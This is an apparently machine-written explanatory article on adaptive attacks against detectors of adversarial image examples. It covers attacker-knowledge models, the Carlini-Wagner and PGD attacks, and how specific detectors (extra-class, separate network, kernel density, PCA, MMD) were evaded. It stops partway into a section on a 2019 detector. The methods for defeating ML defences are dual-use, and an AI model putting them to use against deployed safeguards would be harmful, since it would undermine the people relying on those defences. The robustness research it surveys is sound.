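# Attacks on detectors of adversarial examples, with and without knowledge of the detector

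## What does a detector do, and what may an attacker know about it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Most of the examples studied are images in which a person cannot see the change. Researchers tried for several years to train classifiers that label such inputs correctly, with little success. Around 2016, some turned to the more modest goal of building detectors, which decide whether an input is natural or adversarial and reject the adversarial ones.

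Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten detectors they tested, which came from seven recent papers. The difficulty depended on the detector and on what the attacker knew about it. An attacker with a full copy of the detector can search directly for an image that fools both the detector and the classifier. An attacker without a copy has to train a substitute, attack that, and test whether the resulting image also fools the real detector.

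### Classifiers, distortion and data sets

The classifiers in this literature are neural networks that take in the pixel values of an image and output one number per class, called a logit. The logits for an image $x$ are written $Z(x)$. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The label is the class with the highest logit, which also has the highest probability. Whether an attacker works with logits or probabilities still matters a good deal, because when a network is confident, the softmax makes the other classes' probabilities so small that they hardly change when their logits do. With two classes at logits 12 and 2, the second has a probability of about 0.00005. Raising its logit to 4, a fifth of the way to a tie,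 increases the probability to only about 0.0003.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives the image any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce a particular wrong label chosen beforehand, such as "airplane" for an image of a truck. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that papers proposing attacks usually report targeted ones, while papers proposing defences usually report untargeted ones, because those choices make their own results stronger. Success rates from the two kinds of paper are therefore hard to compare directly. The 2017 study of the ten detectors uses targeted attacks throughout.

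Two measures of how slightly an image has been changed are common. The $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The two can rank changes differently. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels of a small greyscale image by 0.1 gives an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1 and an $L_2$ distance of 2.8, while flipping one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 by both measures. Neither measure matches human perception exactly.

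Three data sets recur:

- MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each. Ordinary networks label over 99% of them correctly.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of object. It is a harder task; the network in the 2017 study reached 91.5%.
- ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. One widely used network for it takes in 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, which gives an attacker some 268,000 numbers to adjust.

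Larger images are, if anything, easier to attack. In the 2017 study, adversarial examples for undefended networks lay at an average $L_2$ distance of 2.05 from the original on MNIST and only 0.169 on CIFAR-10. People begin to notice something odd in MNIST images at a distance of around 3.8. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel could make an ImageNet network err.

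### The two standard attacks

That 2016 paper introduced what everyone now calls the Carlini-Wagner attack. It looks for the smallest distortion that gives a chosen wrong label $t$. Stated that way, the problem is awkward for a computer, because a label flips all at once and offers no slope to follow downhill. The attack replaces the requirement with a loss function, a quantity that falls smoothly as the image gets closer to fooling the classifier, and solves

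$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x')$$

where $x$ is the natural image, $x'$ the altered one, and

$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If the highest other logit is 7 and the target's is 4, the loss is 3. If the target's logit rises to 9, the difference is −2, but the confidence margin $\kappa$ limits how far the loss can fall. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss stops at 0 once the target draws level, and the attack then only reduces the distortion. With $\kappa = 5$, the loss keeps falling until the target leads by 5. A larger $\kappa$ requires more distortion but makes the classifier more confident in its wrong answer, which helps when the attacker cannot see the model under attack.

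The constant $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to changing the label relative to staying close to the natural image. If $c$ is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the search distorts the image more than necessary. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, and values above 1 always worked but gave worse examples. The attack therefore uses binary search to look for the smallest value that still succeeds. In the original experiments this took 20 rounds for each image, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in every round. The search runs over a new variable $w$, where $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, so every pixel stays between 0 and 1 for any value of $w$.

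Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after trying seven candidates. Another candidate used the same margin but computed it from the probabilities instead of the logits. With randomly chosen target classes, it succeeded on 44% of MNIST images, while the logit version succeeded on all of them. The gradient of a loss built on probabilities is tiny near the natural image (they measured about $2^{-20}$ in one case) and grows to about one half near the adversarial example, so a constant $c$ large enough to start the search is far too large by the end. The logits change at a roughly even pace, so a single $c$ can work throughout the search.

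Projected gradient descent (PGD) turns the question round. The attacker fixes a distortion limit $\varepsilon$ in advance and looks for the worst image within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual yardstick, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. It starts from a random point inside the limit and repeats one update. For the $L_\infty$ distance the update is

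$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i - \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla \ell(x_i))\big).$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would lower the attacker's loss. Taking only the sign means that every pixel moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection then pulls back any pixel that has strayed too far. With a limit of 0.3, a pixel that began at 0.50 may lie anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80, and a step that lands on 0.805 gets clipped to 0.80. (Mądry and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign, because they push the classifier's own training loss up where the version here pushes the attacker's loss down.)

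Their settings have become conventional. On MNIST they used a limit of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, and on CIFAR-10 a limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale with steps of 2. The limit has to stay well below 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, because an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture plain grey, and no classifier could be expected to label it correctly.

To test whether PGD finds the worst image or just a bad one, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, they tested classifiers without detectors, and a loss that also includes a detector can be much harder to optimize.

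Papers usually report Carlini-Wagner results as an average distortion, and PGD results as a success rate (or the classifier's remaining accuracy) at a given distortion limit. The components of the two attacks can be swapped, and Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. This made little difference against a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attack, which kept 45.8% accuracy under their own loss and 46.8% under the Carlini-Wagner loss.

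### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Nearly every detector computes a score for the input and compares it with a threshold. Some train a second neural network on natural and adversarial images to estimate how likely the input is to be adversarial, and use that estimate as the score. Others use a statistic as the score. Kernel density estimation, which Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017, measures how close the classifier's internal representation of an image is to those of training images with the same label, and rejects the image if the score is too low. Feinman and colleagues also proposed a dropout test, which runs an image through the classifier many times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and rejects the image if the outputs disagree too much.

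The detector's operator picks the threshold, which affects two rates. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector rejects. The false positive rate is the share of natural inputs that it rejects. A stricter threshold raises both rates.

A detector by Metzen and colleagues, which reads the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, shows why both the true positive rate and the false positive rate matter. It caught 99% of adversarial examples from two older and weaker attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's own attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, at a false positive rate of 28%. They found the detector difficult to train, so a better-tuned version might have done somewhat better. Suppose 10,000 images arrive and 100 of them are adversarial. At those rates the detector rejects 81 of the 100 adversarial images and 2,772 of the 9,900 natural ones, so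 about 97% of the images it rejects are natural. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would reject only 99 natural images, which is why Carlini and Wagner ask for the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

A detector's accuracy alone can be very misleading. A detector that rejects 20% of adversarial images and no natural ones is useful, while one that rejects all adversarial images and 80% of natural ones is worthless. Yet both are right 60% of the time on a set with equal numbers of natural and adversarial images.

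An attack on a guarded classifier has to get the wrong label and stay on the right side of the threshold. It helps to do both by a clear margin. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues observed that a defender can slightly adjust the threshold to stop an attack that barely crosses the boundary. They advised attackers to aim for high confidence instead. The margin $\kappa$ serves a similar purpose.

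A detector can also score well because of a quirk in the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images put unusual weight on the late principal components, the directions in which natural images vary least. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and traced it to the border pixels. MNIST digits are centered, so these pixels are almost always exactly zero in natural images, but the attacks changed them slightly. CIFAR-10 images have no such blank border, and the same measurement showed no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images there. Results on MNIST alone therefore deserve some suspicion.

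### What the attacker knows

The 2017 study distinguishes three attackers. A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the classifier, the detector and the parameters of both, and can attack both at once. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or the exact training data.

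Carlini and Wagner credit this scheme to Biggio and colleagues, who experimented on software that flags malicious PDF files. The earlier paper describes two of the attackers: one with perfect knowledge, and one with limited knowledge, who knows the type of classifier and trains a substitute on their own data. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study added the zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware of the detector. The earlier paper could hardly have included this attacker, because the classifier under attack was itself the detector, while the 2017 study considered a classifier with a separate detector.

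When the classifier and detector are separate models, Carlini and Wagner give even the limited-knowledge attacker full access to the classifier and withhold only the detector, so that they can measure how much security the detector adds. Some detectors cannot be separated from the classifier. For example, one design retrains the whole network with an extra class for adversarial inputs. In such cases they withhold the combined model and compare the result with that of an attack on the undefended classifier, which they also withhold.

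Much of the literature instead uses terms from software testing. A white-box attacker sees everything, a black-box attacker sees nothing inside the system, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. White-box roughly matches perfect knowledge, and the US standards agency, NIST (2025), explicitly counts knowledge of any defence as part of it. The other two terms vary in meaning between papers. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call limited knowledge grey-box and zero knowledge black-box, but their zero-knowledge attacker can only send queries to the classifier and read the answers, whereas Carlini and Wagner's knows the classifier fully. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses grey-box for Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker, who knows the classifier but not the defence. Carlini and Wagner themselves call their limited-knowledge attack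 black-box.

| Attacker | Knowledge of the classifier | Knowledge of the detector | Also called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | full | none, unaware of it | grey-box (*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*) |
| Limited-knowledge | full, if it is a separate model | type and training method only | black-box (Carlini and Wagner); grey-box (Biggio and Roli) |
| Perfect-knowledge | full | full | white-box |

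Researchers have complained for years that papers define the attacker's knowledge too loosely. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) urges papers on black-box attacks to state what access the attacker has. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on image classifiers, still found definitions so loose that results were hard to compare, and proposed listing separately what the attacker knows about the model, the data, the training and the defence. For detectors, a simpler fix solves most of the problem. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, rate knowledge of the classifier as white-, grey- or black-box, and separately rate knowledge of the detector as zero, limited or perfect.

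### The order of the tests

More knowledge never hurts an attacker, who can always ignore it. The three tests can therefore be ordered by how much the attacker knows, and some become unnecessary because a detector that fails against one attacker will also fail against an attacker who knows more.

The zero-knowledge test comes first because it is the easiest for a detector to pass. If ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples evade the detector, an attacker who knows about it can use the same examples, so the detector fails all three tests. Kernel density estimation, for example, caught these examples on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it scored the adversarial image as more natural than the original 80% of the time. After that result, Carlini and Wagner continued testing it only on MNIST.

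If the detector passes, the next test is against an attacker with perfect knowledge of it. This is the worst case, and few real attackers will know that much. It is still worth testing, partly because a defender has to commit to a detector first, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. If even complete knowledge does not help an attacker, partial knowledge will not either.

So the limited-knowledge test adds information only when the detector has stopped the zero-knowledge attack but not the perfect-knowledge attack. In that case, it is still unclear whether keeping the detector's parameters secret protects anything.

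The argument holds only for the best attack that each attacker could mount, and experimenters can run only the attacks they have thought of. An example that gets past the detector proves that the detector can fail. If a perfect-knowledge attack fails, the detector may be strong, or someone may have written a poor loss function. The second explanation has often been right. In 2017 hardly any defence came with a test against an attack designed specifically for it, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen recent defences, including detectors, almost all of which had survived such a test by their own designers, and broke every one with better-chosen attacks.

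## How does an attacker who knows the detector build one loss from two goals?

An attacker with perfect knowledge must make the classifier give the altered image the target label while keeping the detector's score on the accepted side of the threshold. Gradient descent lowers a single number, so the attacker needs one loss function that covers both goals.

The obvious approach is to write a loss for each goal and add them with weights. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, did this to their own detector in the paper that proposed it. The detector is a small network attached to a middle layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and it outputs the probability that the input is adversarial. Their attack pushes up the quantity

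$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{\text{cls}}(x', y) + \sigma\, J_{\text{det}}(x', 1),$$

where $J_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's training loss for the true label $y$, and $J_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's training loss for the verdict "adversarial". A high value means that both networks are wrong. The weight $\sigma$ runs from 0, which ignores the detector, to 1, which ignores the classifier. At 1 the attacker has nothing to do, since an unaltered image already passes the detector.

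In practice, Metzen and colleagues took the sign of each gradient and then mixed the signs. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and a step size of 0.25 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, each step moves a pixel by 0.25 where the two signs match. Where they differ, the pixel moves by only 0.1, in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. With no pixel allowed to change by more than 1 in total, $\sigma$ values of 0.3 and 0.4 brought the detector's accuracy close to 50%, which is chance, and cut the classifier's accuracy to below 30%.

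They then retrained the detector on examples that this attack produced against its current version, drawing $\sigma$ at random each time. The retrained detector stayed above 70% accuracy for every weight they tried. That is an improvement, but 70% is not high when guessing gives 50%, and they tested the detector only against the kind of attack they had trained it on.

Where they could, Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study rewrote the classifier and its detector as a single ordinary network and ran their existing attack on it. This mostly let them avoid weighing two losses against each other.

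### When "adversarial" is one of the classes

The easiest detector to attack this way comes from Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They train an ordinary classifier, build adversarial examples against it from the training images, and then train a new network with one extra class for those examples. On MNIST, the new network has eleven classes and rejects any image it assigns to the eleventh. The extra class lowers accuracy on natural digits from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

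Grosse and colleagues reported detection rates for two older attacks. The network caught 99.9% of examples from the fast gradient sign attack, which takes one large step where PGD takes many small ones, and 84% of examples from an attack that alters a small number of pixels. Carlini and Wagner retrained the network on examples from their own, stronger attack. When the attacker was unaware of the network, it caught 98.5% of new examples built on the original classifier and labelled half of the remaining 1.5% correctly. A network trained on untargeted examples also caught targeted ones, and one trained on low-confidence examples also caught high-confidence ones.

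An attacker who has the retrained network does not need a new loss. The Carlini-Wagner loss is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, and "adversarial" is now one of those other classes. Suppose the three ordinary classes have logits 2, 6 and 1, the extra class has a logit of 9, and the target is the second class. The loss is then 9 − 6 = 3. It reaches zero only when the target's logit is as high as every other logit, including the extra class's. If the target's logit is higher than all the others, both goals are met.

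This attack succeeded on every image. The mean $L_2$ distortion was 2.26, 10% higher than the 2.05 on the undefended network. The retrained network had learned to recognise adversarial examples built against the earlier network, but it also had adversarial examples of its own, and none of those had been in its training data.

Grosse and colleagues had claimed that attackers needed a much larger increase in the perturbation. Using the older attacks, they found an increase of 150% on the one data set of their three where the network seldom caught adversarial examples. They concede in a footnote that attacks based on optimisation defeat the approach, but add that such attacks take more computation.

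### Joining a classifier and a detector

Zhitao Gong, Wenlu Wang and Wei-Shinn Ku proposed a close relative in 2017. They build the same training set but leave the classifier alone and train a second network to separate natural from adversarial images. The attacker now faces a classifier with logits $Z_F(x)$ for $N$ classes and a detector with a single logit $Z_D(x)$, which is positive when the detector rejects the image. Carlini and Wagner joined them into one function with $N+1$ outputs:

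$$G(x) = \big(Z_F(x)_1,\;\dots,\;Z_F(x)_N,\;\; m(x)\,[1+Z_D(x)]\big), \qquad \text{where } m(x) \text{ is the classifier's top logit.}$$

The first $N$ outputs of $G$ are the classifier's logits, and the last is the top logit multiplied by one plus the detector's score. Suppose an image has logits 8, 5 and 2. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra output is 1.5 × 8 = 12, so $G$ gives (8, 5, 2, 12) and its label is "adversarial". If the score is −0.5, the extra output is 0.5 × 8 = 4, so $G$ gives (8, 5, 2, 4) and its label is the classifier's own. $G$ therefore behaves like the retrained network of Grosse and colleagues, but without any additional training.

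The attacker then runs the Carlini-Wagner attack on $G$ in place of the classifier. Suppose the target is the second class. When $G$ outputs (8, 5, 2, 12), the loss is 12 − 5 = 7, and the quickest way to lower it may be to reduce the detector's score. At (8, 5, 2, 4), the detector accepts the image, and the loss is 8 − 5 = 3, which depends only on the two leading classes. If the search reaches classifier logits of 5, 8 and 2 with a detector score of −0.5, $G$ outputs (5, 8, 2, 4), and the target leads every other output by at least 3. The loss always uses the largest output other than the target's, so the attacker never has to choose a weight like $\sigma$.

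The confidence margin $\kappa$ also applies to both goals. Once the target has the top logit, its lead over the extra output is $-Z_D(x')$ times that logit. If the target's logit is 8, a margin of 2 requires a detector score of −0.25 or lower. A larger $\kappa$ therefore gives a more confident wrong label and moves the image further from the detector's threshold.

The construction works only if the top logit is positive, a condition that Carlini and Wagner do not state. Suppose the logits are −2, −5 and −7. A detector score of 0.5 makes the extra output 1.5 × (−2) = −3, which is below −2, so $G$ assigns the first class to an image that the detector rejects. A score of −0.5 makes the extra output −1, so $G$ labels the image "adversarial" although the detector accepts it. Because $G$ reverses the detector's verdict, the attack would steer towards images that the detector rejects.

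A network's logits can all be negative, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them. Adding 10 to each of −2, −5 and −7, for example, gives 8, 5 and 3 with the same probabilities. The attacker can therefore add a constant large enough to keep the top logit positive throughout the search. The success rates in the 2017 study suggest that the problem seldom arose there, but anyone who reuses $G$ on another network should check for it.

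Carlini and Wagner used $G$ against both Gong's detector and Metzen's. Metzen's detector reads the classifier's inner layers instead of the image, but the same method applies because those layers are computed from the image and the gradient passes back through them.

| Detector | Caught when the attacker was unaware of it | Mean $L_2$ distortion on MNIST | Mean $L_2$ distortion on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
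| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 | up 8% |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 | up 24% |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | 81%, with 28% false positives | not tested | 0.169 → 0.227, up 34% |

The attack on Gong's detector succeeded on every image. The 34% increase in $L_2$ distance for Metzen's detector is the largest in the table, but the distance was very small to begin with. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 colour values, and a distance of 0.227 spread evenly over them changes each by about one step on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with about 0.8 of a step for the undefended network. Carlini and Wagner could not tell the resulting images from the originals.

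They describe training their copy of Metzen's detector on a fixed set of adversarial examples, so their result applies to the ordinary version and does not directly show how the hardened version would have performed.

### Why the attack needs logits

The constant $c$ is the reason an attacker uses $G$ instead of combining the probabilities that both networks also output.

The attack minimises the squared distance from the natural image plus $c$ times the loss. At distance $d$, the squared distance has a slope of $2d$, which pulls the search back towards the image. If the loss has slope $s$, it pushes the search outwards with strength $cs$. The search stalls where the two balance, at $d = cs/2$.

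In 2016, Carlini and Wagner measured the slope of a loss built on probabilities as roughly one millionth at the start of the search and one half near its end. At the starting slope, a search with $c = 1$ stalls at a distance of about 0.0000005, and reaching a distance of 2 would take a $c$ of about 4 million. But once the slope has grown to one half, the same $c$ gives an outward push of about 2 million against a pull of 4. Distortion then has almost no effect on the search, which follows the steepest route to the target label. The measured constants agree with this arithmetic. For one loss of this type, the attack's final $c$ averaged about a million, and the attack succeeded on only 55% of MNIST images with random targets.

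Using logits avoids the problem. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner measured the target's logit along a straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images to its adversarial example. The logit rose almost linearly with distance, with a correlation above 0.9. The softmax turns this steady rise into an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply.

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a similar comparison on two small CIFAR-10 networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image with its usual logit loss. With a loss computed after the softmax, it succeeded on 88.6% of images for a network trained without regularisation and 93.4% for one trained with weight decay, a technique that discourages large parameters. The softmax loss again did worse, but the drop is much smaller than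 in the 2016 experiments, so its size depends a good deal on the network and the exact loss.

A detector's output can also be expressed as a logit or a probability. If a detector gives an image a logit of 10, the corresponding probability that the image is adversarial is 0.99995. There, the probability changes by only about 0.000045 per unit of logit. At the decision boundary it changes by 0.25 per unit, more than 5,000 times as fast. An attack that followed the gradient of the probability would therefore get almost no guidance on the images whose logits it must lower the most.

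Carlini and Wagner therefore kept $G$ "mostly linear". In the example with a top logit of 8 and a detector score of 0.5, raising the detector's score by one adds 8 to the extra output, and raising the top logit by one adds 1.5. These rates differ by only a factor of about five, so a single $c$ can work for the whole search. The same method rarely worked on the dropout test, whose score comes from probabilities, so that detector needed a different attack.

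### A penalty for low density

Kernel density estimation has no second network whose logit the attacker could use. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, start from the assumption that an adversarial image lies away from the region that natural images of its new class occupy. They look for the gap in the classifier's last hidden layer, where images of the same class lie closer together than they do as raw pixels. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of values in that layer and $X_t$ the set of training images with the label $t$ that the classifier has assigned, the score is

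$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each training image contributes a value near 1 if it is close to $x$ and near 0 if it is far away. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly this value falls with distance. The detector rejects images whose score is too low.

The 2017 study prints this formula without the minus sign that Feinman and colleagues include in their own definition. Without it, the images most like the training data would get the lowest scores, and the detector, which rejects low scores, would reject those images first.

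To get past the detector, Carlini and Wagner added a second term to their attack:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\big(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\big), \qquad \ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - \epsilon,\; 0\big).$$

The logarithm keeps the slope usable for the search, as logits do elsewhere. For example, if a class has a single training image and the bandwidth is 1, the density at distances of 1, 3 and 5 from that image is about 0.37, 0.0001 and 0.00000000001. The density is nearly flat at the far end, so the search would have no usable slope there. The negative logarithm at the same distances is 1, 9 and 25.

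The constant $\epsilon$ is the threshold at which an image counts as natural enough. Carlini and Wagner set it to the median negative log density of the training images. If that median is 4, an image at 9 gets a penalty of 5, and an image at 3 gets none. The penalty is therefore zero when the image is more typical than half the training set, and the attack then optimizes only the label and the distortion.

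They ran the attack in two phases. They first searched for an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually caught. They then started a second search from that example, with the density penalty added to the loss. Using two phases let them choose one value of $c$ for changing the label and another for evading the detector. The second phase kept the loss term for the label, so the search could not evade the detector by returning to the true class. To save time, they estimated the density during the search from 100 randomly chosen training images instead of all of them.

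On MNIST this worked, but the mean distortion rose 86%, from 2.05 to 3.81, which is about where people start to notice something odd in the images. No trained-network detector in the study forced a comparable increase. The figure probably overstates the distortion a real attacker would need. Throughout the study, Carlini and Wagner required their attacks to meet a severe standard, under which the defender tolerates a false positive rate of 50% and still catches only half of the adversarial images. A usable detector would reject perhaps 1% of natural images. Its threshold would be far more lenient than the median, so an image should need less distortion to pass.

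The density detector added nothing on CIFAR-10, where ordinary adversarial examples usually scored as more natural than the originals. Feinman and colleagues, by contrast, had found that 92% of their Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 had a lower density than the original images. They used the version of the attack that changes as few pixels as possible, and their examples lay at an average $L_2$ distance of 2.70 from the originals. The later study used the version that minimises $L_2$ distance, which needs only a small fraction of that on CIFAR-10. Big changes to a few pixels may well produce unusual hidden-layer activations where a faint change across the whole image does not. The classifiers also differed, with 82.6% accuracy in Feinman's experiments and 91.5% in the later study, so the attack may not be the only reason for the conflicting results.

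### Attacking through a preprocessing step

Some of the ten schemes alter the image before it reaches the classifier. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) proposes replacing each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it. This blur can reveal or undo an attack by restoring the correct label, but it does not reject any images. Li and Li found that it recovered most of their adversarial images.

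The blur weakens an attack that doesn't account for it. If the attack raises a single pixel by 0.9, the blur turns that into a rise of 0.1 in each of nine pixels. Carlini and Wagner found that blurring removed the wrong label from 80% of their low-confidence MNIST examples, and that they had to triple the distortion to make examples that kept the wrong label after blurring.

An attacker who knows about the blur can treat it as part of the network, because averaging over a 3-by-3 square is equivalent to a convolutional layer whose nine weights are all fixed at one ninth. The attacker defines $F'(x) = F(\text{blur}(x))$ and attacks $F'$. The gradient then takes the averaging into account, and the search settles on changes that neighbouring pixels share. The blur had tripled the distortion an unaware attacker needed, but the mean distortion on $F'$ was no higher than on the undefended network.

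The same idea defeats two schemes based on principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which a set of images varies and orders them from most to least variation. PCA represents each MNIST image as 784 coefficients, one for each direction. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, divide each coefficient by its usual spread and then compute the variance of the late ones, from the 700th onwards on MNIST and the 2,500th onwards on CIFAR-10. They classify an image as adversarial if this variance is unusually large. In their tests on MNIST, this separated natural from adversarial images perfectly.

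Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to beat their detector. They added terms to the attack loss that grow without limit as the variance approaches one standard deviation above or below the average for natural images, which should keep the search within that range. The attack then found no adversarial examples for MNIST digits and failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried. This looked like good evidence that adversarial images must be unusual in these directions.

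The MNIST signal came from the blank borders around the digits. Carlini and Wagner found that the top two rows of pixels are entirely zero in 99.9% of MNIST images, as are the two leftmost and two rightmost columns, and that the bottom row is entirely zero in 99%. Because these pixels almost never vary, PCA puts them in the last components. The final 74 components account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images, and even that comes from rounding errors. Dividing by such a small spread turns any grey in the border into an enormous coefficient. This would explain why, in the original paper, every fast gradient sign image on MNIST lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the natural average.

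Most of the difference disappeared with only the first 710 components. Carlini and Wagner could not detect any difference on CIFAR-10. The original paper had reported good separation on that dataset, but for weaker attacks that make larger changes.

This suggests that an attacker could simply leave the late components alone. Carlini and Wagner showed that this works by attacking a stricter scheme. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, keep only the first $K$ components and discard the rest before classification. If the matrix $B$ computes those $K$ coefficients and $f_{\text{aux}}$ is a classifier trained on them, the whole system is

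$$f(x) = f_{\text{aux}}(Bx).$$

Like the blur, $B$ is a layer at the front of the network, so the attacker can run the usual attack on $f$. Any change outside the $K$ leading directions adds distortion without affecting the output. So if we ignore the limits on pixel values, the smallest successful change lies within those directions.

Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers on MNIST, with $K$ between 9 and 784. The hardest to attack kept 25 components, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the one that kept all 784. This fits the claim by Bhagoji and colleagues that their defence makes attackers modify inputs by up to five times as much. Carlini and Wagner disagree with them about the baseline. A network that takes in principal components cannot be convolutional, because the components have no positions in an image, and the simpler networks used here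 are already easier to fool without the defence. Even the best of the 26 was less robust and less accurate than almost any ordinary undefended convolutional network.

To check that the defence's lack of benefit was not due to the type of network, Carlini and Wagner tested a variant that discards the late components and then converts the result back into an image, so that a convolutional network can process it. With 25 or more components, the network reached 99% accuracy, but it was no more robust than a convolutional network without the defence.

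These attacks also defeat the detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel. An adversarial image that differs from the original only in the leading components has the same late components, and therefore the same variance, so the detector accepts it whenever it would have accepted the original. The earlier attempt had to balance the variance against the label at every step of the search, but a search confined to the leading components doesn't need to account for the detector.

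### Two detectors that needed no special attack

Two of the ten detectors failed against ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples, so there was no need to build a combined loss for them.

Li and Li's other detector applies PCA to the outputs of the classifier's convolutional layers. A simple linear classifier checks each layer in turn, and the system accepts an image only if every check accepts it. Li and Li reported that it detected more than 85% of adversarial examples. Against the older attack they used, the first stage alone caught 80% without rejecting any natural images. When Carlini and Wagner retrained the detector on examples from their own attack, its true positive rate was 62% on MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of 37% and 40%.

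Their figures for all the stages together are stranger, though the single-stage results are bad enough without them. On MNIST, the full system rejected over 92% of natural images and only 8% of adversarial ones. A system that rejects whatever any stage rejects should catch at least as many adversarial images as its first stage, so they may have used different thresholds for the two measurements.

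The other is a statistical test that Grosse and colleagues proposed alongside their extra class. It judges whole batches. The defender has one set of images known to be natural and another that is either all natural or all adversarial, and asks whether both come from the same distribution. Carlini and Wagner remark that this may be too generous to the defender to be practical. The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest gap that any function $f$ in a chosen family $\mathcal{F}$ shows between its averages on the two sets:

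$$\mathrm{MMD}(\mathcal{F}, X_1, X_2) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\; \mathbb{E}\,[f(X_1)] - \mathbb{E}\,[f(X_2)].$$

To judge whether a gap is large, the defender pools the two sets, splits the pool randomly into halves, and measures the gap between them. The defender repeats the split and measurement many times (1,000 in the 2017 study). If the random splits almost never produce a gap as large as the original, the two sets probably differ.

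The test detected both of the older attacks that Grosse and colleagues had used from batches of 50 images, with less than a one in a thousand chance of a false positive. It did not detect the Carlini-Wagner attack in 100 MNIST images, or even in all 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set. The test compares raw pixel values, and the attack changed them too little to be detected.

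## Why can a plausible loss fail against a weak detector?

A detector may survive its designers' own attack because they designed the attack's loss badly. Some losses improve while the attack gets no closer to success. Others combine the goals of fooling the classifier and evading the detector in a way that makes progress on one undo progress on the other.

### A loss that improves while the attack fails

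*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) proposed one detector for each class. The dog detector, for example, learns to give high logits to natural images of dogs and low logits to images of anything else, including those that PGD has altered to raise the detector's logit. The training is asymmetrical because PGD alters only the images from other classes.

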